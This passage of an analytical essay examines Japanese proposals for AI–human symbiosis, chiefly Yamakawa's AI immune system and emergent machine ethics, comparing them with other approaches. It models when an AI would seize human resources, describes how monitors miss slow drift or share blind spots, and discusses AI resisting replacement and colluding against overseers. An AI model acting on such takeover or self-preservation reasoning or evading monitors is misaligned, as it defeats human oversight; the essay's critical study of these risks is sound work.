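In the manifesto's list of activities, Yamakawa proposed suppressing, in the short term, conflicts in human society that would harm the most advanced AI systems. This proposal fits poorly with a partnership of equals, and the announcement does not specify who would suppress the conflicts.

### The AI immune system

A week after the first dialogue, Yamakawa explained the immune system in more detail. *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes his proposal as a worldwide, decentralised network that would detect harmful AI activity and quickly isolate or shut down the systems responsible. It is meant particularly for what he calls an agent chain reaction, in which one AI agent's behaviour sets off others until the effects are out of control.

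Hayashi gave a theoretical reason to expect AI systems to stray from their instructions. He and Takahashi had derived mathematically that an idealised, maximally intelligent agent tries to keep as many options open as it can. Such an agent would eventually pursue its own aims, so Hayashi thought intelligence alone would never guarantee cooperation.

Kazuya Saginawa, who runs the data science company bitgrit, compared a chain reaction to a pandemic. His company issues digital certificates that prove who made an AI model and that nobody has altered it since, and a community also audits the models. Certificates would help trace a harmful agent to its source, but they would not show how the agent behaves in a group. In Vaid's experiments, copies of the same unaltered model cheated or stayed honest depending on what their teammates had done.

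As well as ethical judgement, the participants wanted simple reflexes, such as shutting down a system within 10 seconds if it uses an abnormal amount of computing resources. The arithmetic of epidemics shows why seconds could matter. Suppose the immune system isolates each misbehaving agent after 10 seconds. If a misbehaving agent draws in another every 20 seconds on average, each draws in an average of half an agent before it is isolated, and the outbreak ends after about two agents in total. If it draws in another every five seconds, each draws in two, and the outbreak keeps doubling.

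Fast reactions leave little time to check for mistakes. Suppose 100 of a million agents are dangerous, and the system recognises 99% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It shuts down 99 dangerous agents and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one shutdown in a hundred is justified. The biological counterpart is an autoimmune disease. Briefly isolating and examining agents before shutting them down would reduce the damage, but some may be running a hospital or a power grid that can't do without them even for a moment.

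Saginawa asked who would decide what counts as harmful in a society of AI systems with different beliefs. Yamakawa answered that disagreements about facts should shrink as evidence accumulates, while disagreements about values need higher-level rules that let different values coexist. But those rules will also embody values. An AI system that refuses its owner's order to help build a weapon might be called defective by its owner and healthy by everyone else. Another suggestion at the event was to let AI systems write the safety rules, which would make the systems' values even more important.

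### Whether coexistence presupposes alignment

One reader of the manifesto objected in an online forum that people would have to solve the alignment problem or the control problem before they could coexist as equals with a superintelligence. Otherwise, the reader argued, the superintelligence would eventually do something people considered catastrophic.

Another participant defended the manifesto, arguing that it implies people should put *more* resources into alignment and control. On this reading, it does not promise equality, because Yamakawa accepts that people would have little to offer an all-powerful superintelligence. It encourages people to look for ways to keep some part of a good life even if control fails. Such ways might exist if a superintelligence were only partly aligned, and finding them might prevent suffering on an enormous scale.

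The announcement called for coexistence on equal terms, and the defence makes the proposal more modest. It also concedes part of the objection. A completely indifferent superintelligence would have no reason of its own to keep a treaty with people, and nobody could rely on it to serve in an immune system protecting them.

Coexistence may still need less than full alignment. A superintelligence with vast resources could keep everyone alive and comfortable with a tiny fraction of them, so it might need only a slight but lasting concern for people, without having to obey them or share most of their aims. But giving an AI system even that much concern, and ensuring it doesn't lead the system to gently end humanity, is itself an alignment problem.

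### Emergent machine ethics

In December 2025 Yamakawa and three colleagues set out how research might make such concern more likely. The field, which they called emergent machine ethics, studies how ethical norms might form as AI systems and people interact, and how people could guide the process towards norms that help everyone live together. They do not expect this to happen automatically and describe it as a hope.

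The research has three pillars.

| Pillar | What researchers would do |
|---|---|
| Ethics Emergence Dynamics | Use game theory and simulations of many learning agents to find out when norms that favour coexistence arise and last |
| Inter-Intelligence Evaluation System | Build a platform on which people and AI systems assess each other's conduct, detect breaches and help AI systems refuse destructive uses, such as writing malware |
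| Human Co-creation Groundwork | Give AI systems their first values, explain the reasons for them and allow more independence by degrees |

Yamakawa and his colleagues would start with familiar alignment methods, in which AI systems learn by imitating people, infer what people want from what they do, and judge their own answers against written principles. Control-centred alignment uses such methods to keep AI systems under lasting human control, whereas Yamakawa's group wants to use them as a starting point for AI systems to develop their own ethics and eventually help people improve theirs. Developers on both sides might therefore do much the same work for some years, but they would disagree about when, if ever, to give up control.

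Yamakawa and his colleagues also argue that how people treat today's AI systems may influence how a superintelligence sees humanity. They suggest treating an AI system's errors as occasions for dialogue, which they hope will build trust. Limits on computing power and communication might also help if they made cooperation more attractive than acting alone.

The first pillar relies on an idea from evolutionary biology. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone follows it, a small number of individuals who follow any other strategy cannot spread. Write *E*(*A*, *B*) for the payoff to someone who follows strategy *A* against someone who follows *B*. Strategy *S* is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative *M*, either

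*E*(*S*, *S*) > *E*(*M*, *S*),

or the two are equal and

*E*(*S*, *M*) > *E*(*M*, *M*).

Under the first condition, a newcomer does worse than the established members. If the newcomer does equally well, the second condition requires the established strategy to do better against newcomers than newcomers do against each other.

Suppose a society of AI systems has a norm against taking electricity that people need. Keeping the norm pays 3, breaking it pays 5, and an agent that the others catch pays a penalty of 4. If they catch a share *c* of all breaches, a cheat earns 5 − 4*c* on average. The norm resists cheats if

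5 − 4*c* < 3, so *c* > 0.5.

For cheats to die out, the society has to catch more than half of all breaches. Cheats earn 2.6 and die out if it catches 60%, but they earn 3.4 and spread if it catches only 40%.

Watching for cheats also lowers an agent's payoff, say by 0.2. Agents that keep the norm and watch then get 2.8, while those that keep it and leave the watching to others get 3. Fewer and fewer agents watch, until the society catches less than half of all breaches and cheating again yields more than keeping the norm. To keep the norm stable, the society would have to reward agents that watch or penalise those that do not.

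Even a stable norm resists only a small number of newcomers with different habits. A company that released a million copies of a new model in one day might bring in enough of them to overturn it. A stable norm can also be terrible for people. The same payoffs would protect a norm under which AI systems supply each other with electricity and cut people off.

Yamakawa and his colleagues recognise that a society of AI systems could settle on norms that don't favour coexistence. They have not yet worked out under what conditions the norms they want would be stable, or how likely the alternatives are. They leave both problems, along with large-scale experiments, to future research, so emergent machine ethics is so far a research agenda.

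### Symbiosis in 2026 and collective predictive coding

The AI Alignment Network's symbiosis chapter, which opened on 1 January 2026, gave these projects a shared organisation. Yamakawa wrote that it would build on post-singularity symbiosis and his plan for an international alliance, and he invited researchers to work on AI immune systems and emergent machine ethics. The chapter's 13 councillors include AI researchers, neuroscientists, philosophers and entrepreneurs. It had not yet formulated its mission when it launched.

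A more confident version of the idea of coexistence has also reached general readers. Nakano's *超知能は人類を滅亡させない。それは文明をいかに変容させ、なお人間に何が残るのか* ("Superintelligence will not destroy humanity: how will it transform civilisation, and what will be left for people?"), from September 2026, reviews a Kodansha book that sets out principles for people and human-level AI to live together. The book rejects the view that superintelligence will make humanity extinct and calls for a redesign of civilisation, including a strategy and policies for Japan. Yamakawa is much less confident, treating extinction as a real danger and symbiosis as the best chance of avoiding it.

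One of the councillors, Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University, had proposed a theory called collective predictive coding, which his colleagues now apply to alignment. It extends predictive coding, the theory that an agent constantly predicts what it will perceive and corrects its beliefs when the predictions fail. Taniguchi's theory holds that a group does something similar through language.

*Atom as an Agent* (2026) illustrates this with several people looking at one apple from different angles. Each sees a slightly different picture, but a shared word links their views into a description of the same object. Each person can also use that word to predict what they will see. On a larger scale, *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) treats a group's symbols as its model of the world, which members revise as they talk to each other and pass on their culture.

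Hayashi presented the theory at the second dialogue as a way for AI agents with completely different designs and experiences to arrive at common concepts. Earlier, Hayashi and Sakamoto (2025), in *From Collective Predictive Coding to Human–AI Synergy*, described its effect with equations that physicists use for particles moved by random collisions. In these equations, a shared language acts as an extra force on what each agent believes.

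*Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (March 2026) turns the theory into an alignment proposal. It addresses harms that come from a whole system, such as the polarisation that results when algorithms maximise each user's engagement. It proposes that people and AI systems adapt to each other by taking part in a shared language. Each agent would still pursue its own rewards, but its training would include an extra term that links its beliefs to those of the group. Together the agents would reduce "collective free energy", roughly a measure of how badly the group's beliefs account for what its members observe.

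A much simpler model gives an idea of what the extra term does. Suppose two agents estimate the same quantity, and one agent's evidence points to 2 while the other's points to 8. Each chooses the belief *z* that minimises

(*z* − *x*)² + *λ*(*z* − *w*)²,

where *x* is its own evidence, *w* is the group's average belief and *λ* is the weight it gives to agreement. If *λ* is 0, they ignore each other. If *λ* is 1, their beliefs move to 3.5 and 6.5, and if it is 9, to 4.7 and 5.3.

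In this simple version everyone drifts towards the middle. The March paper instead aims for a society with several stable clusters of belief, where people with different worldviews live side by side and negotiate. It proposes social mechanisms called "gardeners" to build trust between them.

The adaptation could be very one-sided if AI systems outnumber people. Suppose one person's evidence points to 2 and nine AI systems' evidence points to 8. The average is 7.4. If *λ* is 1, the person's belief moves from 2 to 4.7, while the AI systems' beliefs move only from 8 to 7.7. If AI systems came to produce most of what everyone reads, people might do nearly all the adapting without anyone forcing them to.

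Hayashi proposed "cognitive warfare against AI" for situations in which people cannot physically shut AI systems down. People would use the language they share with AI agents to try to change what groups of agents believe, much as parties try to persuade voters in an election campaign. AI systems could use the same method on people, and Hayashi warned that language can plant false beliefs as well as spread knowledge.

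Even honest communication solves only part of the problem. Collective predictive coding explains how agents come to agree about what the world is like, and that agreement would prevent many misunderstandings like those among Yamakawa's agents on their imaginary planet. But agents that agree on the facts can still have conflicting interests, just as two countries can agree on where a river runs and still go to war over its water.

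## How the five approaches differ on control, peace and the place of humans

The five approaches differ most over what happens when the interests of AI systems and people conflict. The last row of the table describes Yamakawa's position since 2023.

| Approach | Main actors | Where danger comes from | What keeps the peace | Place of people | Must people keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Competing machine minds | Poverty, or the collapse of property rights | Law that the machines need for themselves | Retired owners of capital | No, but they should use it while they have it |
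| Drexler | Bounded AI services and their users | Misuse, deception and collusion | Services that check each other, and strong defences | Clients who choose between plans | Yes, over important decisions |
| Critch | Firms, states and their AI systems | Competition that nobody can stop | Rules and norms that bind all competitors | Owners and citizens who may lose their influence | Yes, at least enough to stop harmful changes |
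| Cooperative AI | AI agents and those they act for | Misunderstanding, conflict and collusion | Communication, commitments and institutions | The people whose aims the agents serve | Yes, with the help of alignment research |
| Yamakawa and colleagues | A society of AI systems living alongside people | Uncontrollable AI, and people with catastrophic weapons | Shared ethics, and AI systems that restrain each other | Partners at first, later dependants | No, since they will probably lose it |

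People set the aims of Drexler's services and of the agents in cooperative AI, and somebody has to notice when a system strays from those aims. Hanson and Yamakawa ask what would protect people who can no longer do this. Critch also thinks people could lose control, but he sees that loss as the disaster to prevent.

### A shortage of electricity

Suppose a region can generate 1,000 megawatts. On a cold evening its towns need 600, and five freight firms need 60 each for their electric lorries and cold stores, which leaves 100 to spare. Each firm has an AI agent that books its power a day ahead, and other AI agents run the grid. One freight agent expects a shortage and books 90 megawatts to be safe. The others see the spare capacity shrinking and do the same. Together they hold 450 megawatts, so the towns get only 550 and about one home in twelve goes without heating.

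Hanson would probably ask who owns the power. If the towns had bought contracts for 600 megawatts in the autumn, the freight agents would have to buy any extra power from them, at a price the towns accepted. Firms could also carry insurance that pays for any harm their agents do. But contracts help only towns that can afford them, and the owner of a warehouse full of food may be able to outbid a poor neighbourhood. The grid agents also have to enforce the contracts, and if they depend on the freight firms and not on the towns, they might honour only the firms' contracts.

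Drexler traces the problem to giving one agent a task as broad as keeping the lorries moving. He would separate forecasting from booking, have other services challenge the forecasts, and let unused bookings lapse. People would choose a rationing plan before the winter, while they have time to think, and software would carry it out minute by minute. This could fail if all five firms bought forecasts from the same model, because they would all overestimate the shortage on the same evening. A firm that gave its agent more freedom might also deliver more goods than its careful rivals.

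Critch would expect little from correcting the agent that started the hoarding. Another agent would start the next week, because a firm that books 60 megawatts while its rivals book 90 risks running short. A limit of 65 megawatts on every firm would keep the total at 325 and leave the towns 675. But the firms might then move their depots to a neighbouring region without a limit, and the first region might drop its limit to win them back. Officials may also hesitate to punish the firms, because the towns get their food from them.

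In cooperative AI terms, this is mostly a failure of coordination. Each firm would be content with 60 megawatts if it were sure the others would book no more. The agents could share their forecasts, and each could promise to release its extra 30 megawatts if all the others did the same, with a penalty for breaking the promise. But because the towns are not party to the deal, the five firms could just as easily agree to keep 90 each. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post about futures with many AI systems, suggests giving people AI representatives that would find, negotiate and help enforce deals for them. A town's representative could join the talks, but the firms would have to listen only if the town could withhold something they wanted, such as the use of its roads.

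Yamakawa's answer would be the AI immune system, for which his group, the ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, has published a design in *AI Immune System (AIS)*. Sensors close to each agent look for unusual behaviour and resource use. Local guardians can restrict an agent's resources immediately, and regional hubs decide harder cases by a vote among monitoring systems, which takes one to three seconds. The whole response should take 15 to 30 seconds, so the heating would be restored before the houses got cold.

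The sensors detect departures from an agent's established pattern, so slow changes are hard to catch. If each freight agent had raised its booking by one megawatt a day for a month, no single day would have looked unusual. Restricting a freight agent could also stop food deliveries. The design is mostly a plan. Under it, people keep making the decisions until 2027, so for now an alarm would go to a person.

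*Why We Need an AI Immune System Now*, by the ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, defends the idea of an AI immune system against Yampolskiy, who argues that neither people nor AI monitors can reliably monitor AI systems more capable than people, because nobody can predict what abilities a system will develop. The Chapter replies that its monitors would mainly watch what systems do and rely less on prediction, and that deceiving a network of monitors becomes exponentially harder as the network grows. The second claim is true only if the monitors make different mistakes, because copies of one monitor may all miss the same thing, as with the AI critics Drexler proposes.

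The chapter also argues that digital beings have less reason to exploit each other than living things do, because copying information takes almost no resources and sharing it does not use it up. The freight agents are short of electricity, however, and a megawatt that runs a cold store cannot also heat a home. Inoue recognises this danger in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a 2026 paper that applies Aristotle's types of government to AI. She considers the ecosystem scenario the most promising of the futures she compares, because agents that depend on each other have a reason to keep the whole system stable. But she adds that it could decay into "mob rule" if agents used up shared resources or passed errors through the network. Her argument protects people only as long as other agents depend on them.

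A sensible region would combine several of these remedies. It could buy contracts, cap bookings and install monitors without contradicting any of the five approaches. But each remedy needs somebody who can make the freight agents comply. If the agents become strong enough to ignore the grid operator, the town and the courts, they will need their own reasons to leave the towns their 600 megawatts.

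### Why a stronger party might keep a bargain

Suppose that an AI system, or a group of them acting together, gains *b* a year from cooperating with people. If it seized their resources, it would gain *s* a year instead, but it would first have to pay a one-off cost *c*, which covers the fighting, the damage and the risk of failure. Let *d* be its discount factor, which is higher the more patient it is. Cooperating for ever is worth *b* / (1 − *d*), and seizing is worth *s* / (1 − *d*) − *c*. The bargain therefore holds if

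*c* ≥ (*s* − *b*) / (1 − *d*).

With *b* = 3, *s* = 4 and *d* = 0.9, cooperating is worth at least as much to the AI as seizing only if seizing brings an expected loss of at least 10, which is more than three years' gains from cooperation. The risk of failure alone could account for this loss. If a failed attempt would leave the AI with nothing, an attempt with a 75% chance of success is worth 0.75 × 40 = 30, the same as cooperating.

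Patience makes this bargain harder to keep. In the repeated game between two firms, patience helped because each firm could punish the other later. People who have lost everything can't punish anyone, so a seizure brings a one-time loss and a permanent gain. At *d* = 0.99, that loss has to be at least 100 for the bargain to hold. An AI system that expects to run for centuries may be very patient.

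The terms also tend to change in the AI systems' favour. As the systems learn to do more of what people do, they gain less from cooperating, and as they grow stronger, seizing costs them less. If *b* falls from 3 to 1 while *d* stays at 0.9, the required cost rises from 10 to 30. An AI system that foresaw this would have good reason to wait, so even many years of good behaviour would be weak evidence that the bargain would last.

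Most of the approaches try to raise *c*. Hanson argues that machines that robbed people would weaken the property rights they need among themselves. Drexler wants defences in place before dangerous agents exist, and arrangements in which one honest system can expose a plot. Cooperative AI adds monitoring and penalties. Yamakawa's immune system would also raise *c*, if enough AI systems sided with people.

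Drexler changes *d* as well. Next year's gains don't count in the decisions of a service whose task ends this evening, so its *d* is zero and a loss of 1 is enough to deter it, instead of 10. This reduction depends on people doing without AI systems that pursue long-term goals.

Another part of Hanson's argument concerns the gap between *s* and *b*. If people own only a very small share of the economy, others gain little by taking it. With *s* at 3.05, a cost of 0.5 is enough to protect them. This fits his expectation that future agents would be more likely to respect people's modest claims to land or sunlight than a claim to most of the world's income. On this view, people would be safer if they were comfortable but not conspicuously rich.

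Cooperative AI tries to raise *b*, since agents that understand each other and keep their promises can find more deals worth making. But the same skills could lower *c* if they made it easier for AI systems to organise a seizure together.

Critch's stories fit the model least well, because nobody in them decides to seize anything. The freight agents book a little more power each day. Suppose a complete seizure consists of 100 small steps, each worth 0.01 a year to whoever takes it. A penalty of 0.1 would deter each step, but people rarely object to something so small, so there may be no penalty at all. A firm that holds back while the others advance also gains less from cooperating than before. Critch proposes changing the competition so that a firm loses less by holding back.

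### Yamakawa's reliance on motives

Yamakawa has considered most of these terms, including ways for people to be useful to AI or to threaten it, but he expects human bargaining power to run out. Yamakawa and Matsuo thought that people and digital life would benefit each other only until computers could fully reproduce human intelligence and robots could outdo the human body. After that, only people would benefit. Much like Hanson, they thought property rights could keep the peace in the early stages, but they expected that a protective AI society would later have to look after people.

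People could try to slow this process by keeping AI systems dependent on them for repairs, energy and new chips. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) asked language models to rate how hard it would be for AI systems to acquire 21 technologies they would need to maintain themselves. He concluded that complete independence could take more than a century with the technology of the time, and much less with human help. The forecast relies on the general knowledge of 2024 models, so it is a rough guide at best. Yamakawa also warned that if AI systems wanted to survive and people deliberately kept them dependent, the two sides could become lasting opponents.

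He therefore relies mainly on changing AI systems' goals. Suppose that, in the model, people would lose 20 a year if an AI seized their resources, and that the AI gives each unit of their loss a weight *w* compared with its own gains. Seizing is worth 4 − 20*w* a year to the AI. If *w* is 0.05, so that the AI cares about people's losses a twentieth as much as about its own gains, this equals the 3 it gets from cooperating, and the bargain holds even if the AI loses nothing in the seizure.

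However, the required concern would grow if the AI found better uses for human resources. If *s* rose to 8, for example, *w* would have to be 0.25. The concern also has to last. This is a particular difficulty for Yamakawa, because one of his main arguments against control is that an AI's interest in its own survival will displace the goals people give it. Yamakawa and Matsuo admitted that nothing would guarantee the survival of values friendly to people. They suggested that human-like digital minds might speak for humanity inside the AI society, but those minds would have to keep proving useful to that society.

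The ALIGN Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter answers the general problem by arguing that instrumental convergence can support stability. AI systems that seek to survive also have an interest in a stable society, so rules based on that interest should last longer than rules imposed from outside, which invite evasion. This may well be true of rules against attacking other AI systems. A rule that protects people would get the same support only if harming people threatened the society's stability, which brings the argument back to *c*. The chapter describes its work on human-friendly norms as raising a probability without giving a guarantee, which is a weaker promise than its plans might suggest.

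### Trade and legal rights for AI

The calculation above assumes that the AI expects people to leave it running. Suppose it sees a 20% chance each year that they will shut it down. Cooperating is then worth only

3 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 10.7,

while a successful seizure is still worth 40 before its cost. The required cost rises from 10 to about 29. The power to shut a system down can therefore work in both directions. It makes a seizure riskier for the AI, but if the AI expects people to use that power anyway, it has less to lose by trying.

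In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that current law creates this kind of trap. They point out that an AI system is its company's property, and that a company whose system shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%. A capable system would expect the company to replace or reprogram it, and so have a reason to resist. Its resistance would give people, including governments, a stronger reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling or destroying the other, even though both would be better off at peace.

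They argue that threatening the AI with punishment would not help much, since a system that already expects to be shut down has little more to fear. A simple right not to be shut down would not help much either, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems became more capable, and it would benefit one side only at the other's expense.

They propose to give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, although they are not human and often have goals that other people don't share. An AI system might, for example, supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use for its own purposes. Each trade leaves both sides a little better off, and billions of future trades could be worth more to both than winning a war. In the model above, the rights raise *b*. If trade raised it from 3 to 4, the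 AI would gain nothing by seizing, whatever the cost.

Salib and Goldstein do not expect a single contract for peace to work, because if the AI broke it, nobody would be left to take the AI to court. This is a serious problem for Yamakawa's proposed treaty of mutual defence between people and AI systems. His group answers that other AI systems would enforce the treaty, and the immune system's design includes software that automatically detects breaches of international agreements. But detecting a breach is easier than enforcing the treaty, which would still require most of the powerful AI systems to side with people.

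The main objection to AI rights is that people may have nothing left to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage would still let people trade with AI systems that were better at everything. Suppose an AI system earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs and could inspect a power line in one hour, while a person would need ten. The AI system gains by paying the person anything less than $1,000 for the inspection, so the person could earn nearly $100 an hour.

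This works because the AI's time is scarce. If it can start a copy of itself for $2 an hour, the copy can inspect the line in one hour, so the person's ten hours of work are worth at most $2, or 20 cents an hour. Hanson's uploads drove wages down in the same way. Comparative advantage implies that some trade will be worthwhile, but the price may be too low for a person to live on. It also doesn't show that the AI would do better by trading with people than by taking the land that grows their food.

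AI rights therefore look most useful while people still have skills, materials or consent that AI systems need. They also carry a risk, since AI systems that can own property can legally accumulate a great deal of it, as the robots do in Critch and Tsimerman's story. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights would not prevent every conflict. They see the rights as a foundation for legal duties, because an AI system with property and a future in the economy has something to lose if it breaks the law.

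### Who should hold the most dangerous technologies

Yamakawa differs most from the other approaches by proposing that friendly AI systems control catastrophic technologies, such as nuclear weapons. Hanson would rely on law, and Drexler would have people direct their own defences. Critch and Tsimerman leave the question open. Cooperative AI research might help governments verify an arms agreement, but it does not call for an AI guardian.

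Handing over the weapons lowers *c* in the model because people give up one of the few things that could make a seizure costly. They may be giving up less than it seems, since Yamakawa (2024) expected a superintelligence to have weapons of mass destruction anyway. Even so, people would then rely almost entirely on the guardian's motives.

The risk of putting an AI system in charge of missiles depends largely on whether it can only veto launches or can also launch missiles alone. With only a veto, it could not start a war by itself, but nobody could launch a missile without its agreement. If there were a 1% chance each year that people would wrongly launch a missile, and the AI failed to stop one wrongful launch in ten, the risk would fall to 0.1% a year. The AI could still disarm people by refusing every launch. If it could launch missiles alone, its own mistakes and bad intentions would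 become new sources of danger, and nobody could overrule it.

The published design for the immune system falls somewhere between the two. It covers catastrophic acts that people commit through AI as well as misbehaviour by AI systems, and its designers want it to run almost without human involvement between 2032 and 2035. But it leaves decisions about the gravest threats to humans, even though the main argument for the system is that human judgement is too slow. Its designers still have to decide whether keeping a human in charge matters more in a crisis than deciding within 30 seconds.

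In November 2026, leaders of American AI companies argued in public about a similar question. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once AI has proved better than people at averting disasters, insisting on human control would be unreasonable and perhaps wrong. Mills also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as having said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often called for human control and that the company trains its models not to undermine human oversight.

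Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Altman's colleague Dean Ball told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcomed it. If Ball is right, Yamakawa is unusual mainly in stating that expectation openly and planning for a handover.

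Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often desirable. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with Amodei. Axios stood by its original story.

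Yamakawa's guardian clearly governs, by Amodei's distinction. It would decide what people may do with their most powerful weapons, and could restrain people by force. Amodei wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Yamakawa would give up some self-determination for security because he thinks humanity may otherwise destroy itself.

Many decisions are harder to classify. Scheduling lorries and balancing an electricity grid are both tasks, but when there is too little power for everyone, the agent that balances the grid also decides which homes lose power. A firm could automate one task after another, each for good reasons, until AI systems were making most of the decisions that people used to make through politics. This could happen even if the systems never requested that authority, just as the freight agents in the example never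 requested authority over the towns.

Supporters of handing decisions to AI often point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once statistics show the cars are safer. Cars make millions of trips, so researchers can compare their accident rates with those of human drivers. They can't do this for a nuclear guardian, because they would have to watch it run for about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that its chance of causing one was below 0.1% a year. Simulated crises could provide more cases, but the symbiosis chapter itself cites the warning that AI models have learned to tell tests from real use.

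Amodei, Altman and Wang speak as though people will be able to choose whether to hand over control. Yamakawa expects people to lose control regardless, and wants them to use the remaining time to influence what kind of AI takes over. If he is right, even an unproven AI guardian might be better than an indifferent AI. If people can still refuse, he needs much stronger evidence that a guardian would be safe, because people could later reverse a mistaken refusal but probably not a mistaken handover.

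## What dates, citations and contacts say about the origin of the Japanese work

Yamakawa's group believes that the AI guardian sets its work apart from other proposals for coexistence. In December 2025 Yamakawa and three colleagues compared their ideas with two American ones. Organic alignment, from the company Softmax, models AI on the cooperation of cells in a body. *After Alignment*, by the philosopher Benjamin Bratton, criticises human-centred thinking and describes intelligence as developing on a planetary scale. Yamakawa's group wrote that nuclear war and bioterrorism get little attention in either, and argued that taking those dangers seriously leads to the idea of putting a friendly superintelligence in charge of the most dangerous technologies.

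The guardian also has an English-language precedent, which Yamakawa acknowledged. When he proposed an AI peacekeeper in 2019, he cited Torres both for a similar system and for the danger that motivated it, the growing number of people able to destroy civilisation. He may not have learned of this danger from Torres, because he had already described it to the Future of Life Institute in April 2017. But in that interview he linked it to a warning by the British physicist Stephen Hawking.

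### What the Japanese authors cite

Yamakawa's June 2024 paper, *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, lists 23 works. Six are his own, one of them written with Hayashi. The other 17 are in English and by authors outside Japan. Bostrom wrote or co-wrote four of them.

Yamakawa seems to have relied on English-language writers for his account of the danger from AI and mostly on his own work for the response. He cites Bostrom and Omohundro for the premise that a superintelligence will try to preserve itself, and Yudkowsky for the difficulty of keeping human values. When he discusses how a society of AI systems might stay peaceful, he cites his own papers. He cites Hanson's *The Age of Em* only once, in support of research on new social and political systems for people, and not in his discussion of peace among machines.

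He does not cite Drexler, Critch or research on cooperative AI. Three other texts from his circle show a similar pattern.

| Text | Main outside sources | Cites Hanson, Drexler, Critch or cooperative AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Takahashi on four scenarios, 2018 | Bostrom, the writer Vernor Vinge, physics, distributed computing | No |
| Yamakawa on post-singularity symbiosis, June 2024 | Bostrom, Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell, Yampolskiy | Hanson, once |
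| Yamakawa and colleagues on emergent machine ethics, December 2025 | Softmax, Bratton, evolutionary game theory, standard alignment methods | No |
| Inoue on forms of government, 2026 | Bostrom, Omohundro, Aristotle, political science | No |

Four texts are a small sample, and workshop papers have short reference lists. Still, Takahashi and Inoue, who wrote the two texts that describe multipolar futures in detail, both took those futures from Bostrom. Takahashi also took the singleton scenario from him. He adapted Bostrom's framework and added a good deal to it, drawing the limits he placed on AI from other sources, mostly in physics and computer science.

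The paper on emergent machine ethics resembles work on cooperative AI more than you would expect from its references. Both use game theory and simulations of many learning agents to study when cooperation lasts. But they could have taken these methods from the same older research, since biologists and economists had used game theory to study cooperation for decades. Yamakawa drew on multi-agent planning in 2019, a year before Dafoe and colleagues named the field of cooperative AI.

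Yamakawa's group also knew of work that it did not cite. In August 2025 he chaired a panel on emergent machine ethics for SIG-AGI, a Japanese research group on artificial general intelligence. One panellist, Naoto Iwahashi, told him that researchers at international conferences had discussed the difficulty of cooperation since 2019 without much progress. The paper Yamakawa's group published four months later mentions none of that work, perhaps because the group did not find it useful.

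At the same event, someone in the audience suggested that people might learn to see AI systems as their children and successors. Hanson holds this view, but nobody mentioned him. The audience member may have read Hanson, heard the idea from someone else or thought of it independently, and we can't tell which from a list of references.

### A disagreement that suggests independence

Yamakawa's remarks about collusion on that panel are better evidence than a missing citation. He expected only some 10 to 100 AI systems to have the authority to make final decisions, because a larger number would be more likely to run out of control or conspire without people knowing. Drexler had argued the opposite, that collusion becomes harder to organise as more systems have to take part.

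Each can be right under different conditions. Suppose every AI system has an independent 1% chance of turning harmful in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 10% with 10 systems and 63% with 100. If one harmful system can cause a catastrophe, having fewer systems is safer.

Suppose instead that one report can stop a plot, as in Drexler's hospital, and that each system has a 10% chance of reporting it. The plot stays secret in 35% of cases with 10 systems, but in only about 0.003% with 100, so having many systems is safer here. The right number therefore depends on whether one bad system can do the damage or one honest system can prevent it.

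Yamakawa's fear follows naturally from his 2017 example of people with bombs in a small room. If he had taken his ideas about AI systems watching each other from Drexler, he would probably have explained why he disagreed about the numbers, but he gave no sign of knowing Drexler's argument.

### Yamakawa's contacts with researchers abroad

Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that he had twice discovered that someone else had his idea first. Around 1990 he began working on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. It took him about two years to find out that Chris Watkins had introduced Q-learning, an important method of this kind, at about the same time. In the late 1990s he became interested in what people now call recursive self-improvement, and realised only in the late 2000s that others had thought of it long before.

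These are one man's recollections, some of them about events more than 25 years earlier. They are believable, though, and describe someone who works on a problem first and finds the related literature later. The same could have happened with symbiosis.

But when he wrote his note on an ecosystem of intelligent agents in July 2015, he had known about earlier work on the singularity for several years and had already encountered English-language thinking about the dangers of AI. Around 2011–12 he answered a survey by Bostrom and others at the Future of Humanity Institute on when human-level AI would arrive, and guessed 2023. In mid-2015 he was repeating Omohundro's warning about a chess machine that copies itself. However, the survey's question about dates could hardly have given him the idea of an ecosystem.

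Contacts became more frequent in 2017. Matsuo, who later wrote with Yamakawa about handing power to digital life, attended the Future of Life Institute's conference in Asilomar, California. In March, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, spoke at the Tokyo forum where Yamakawa suggested a network kill switch.

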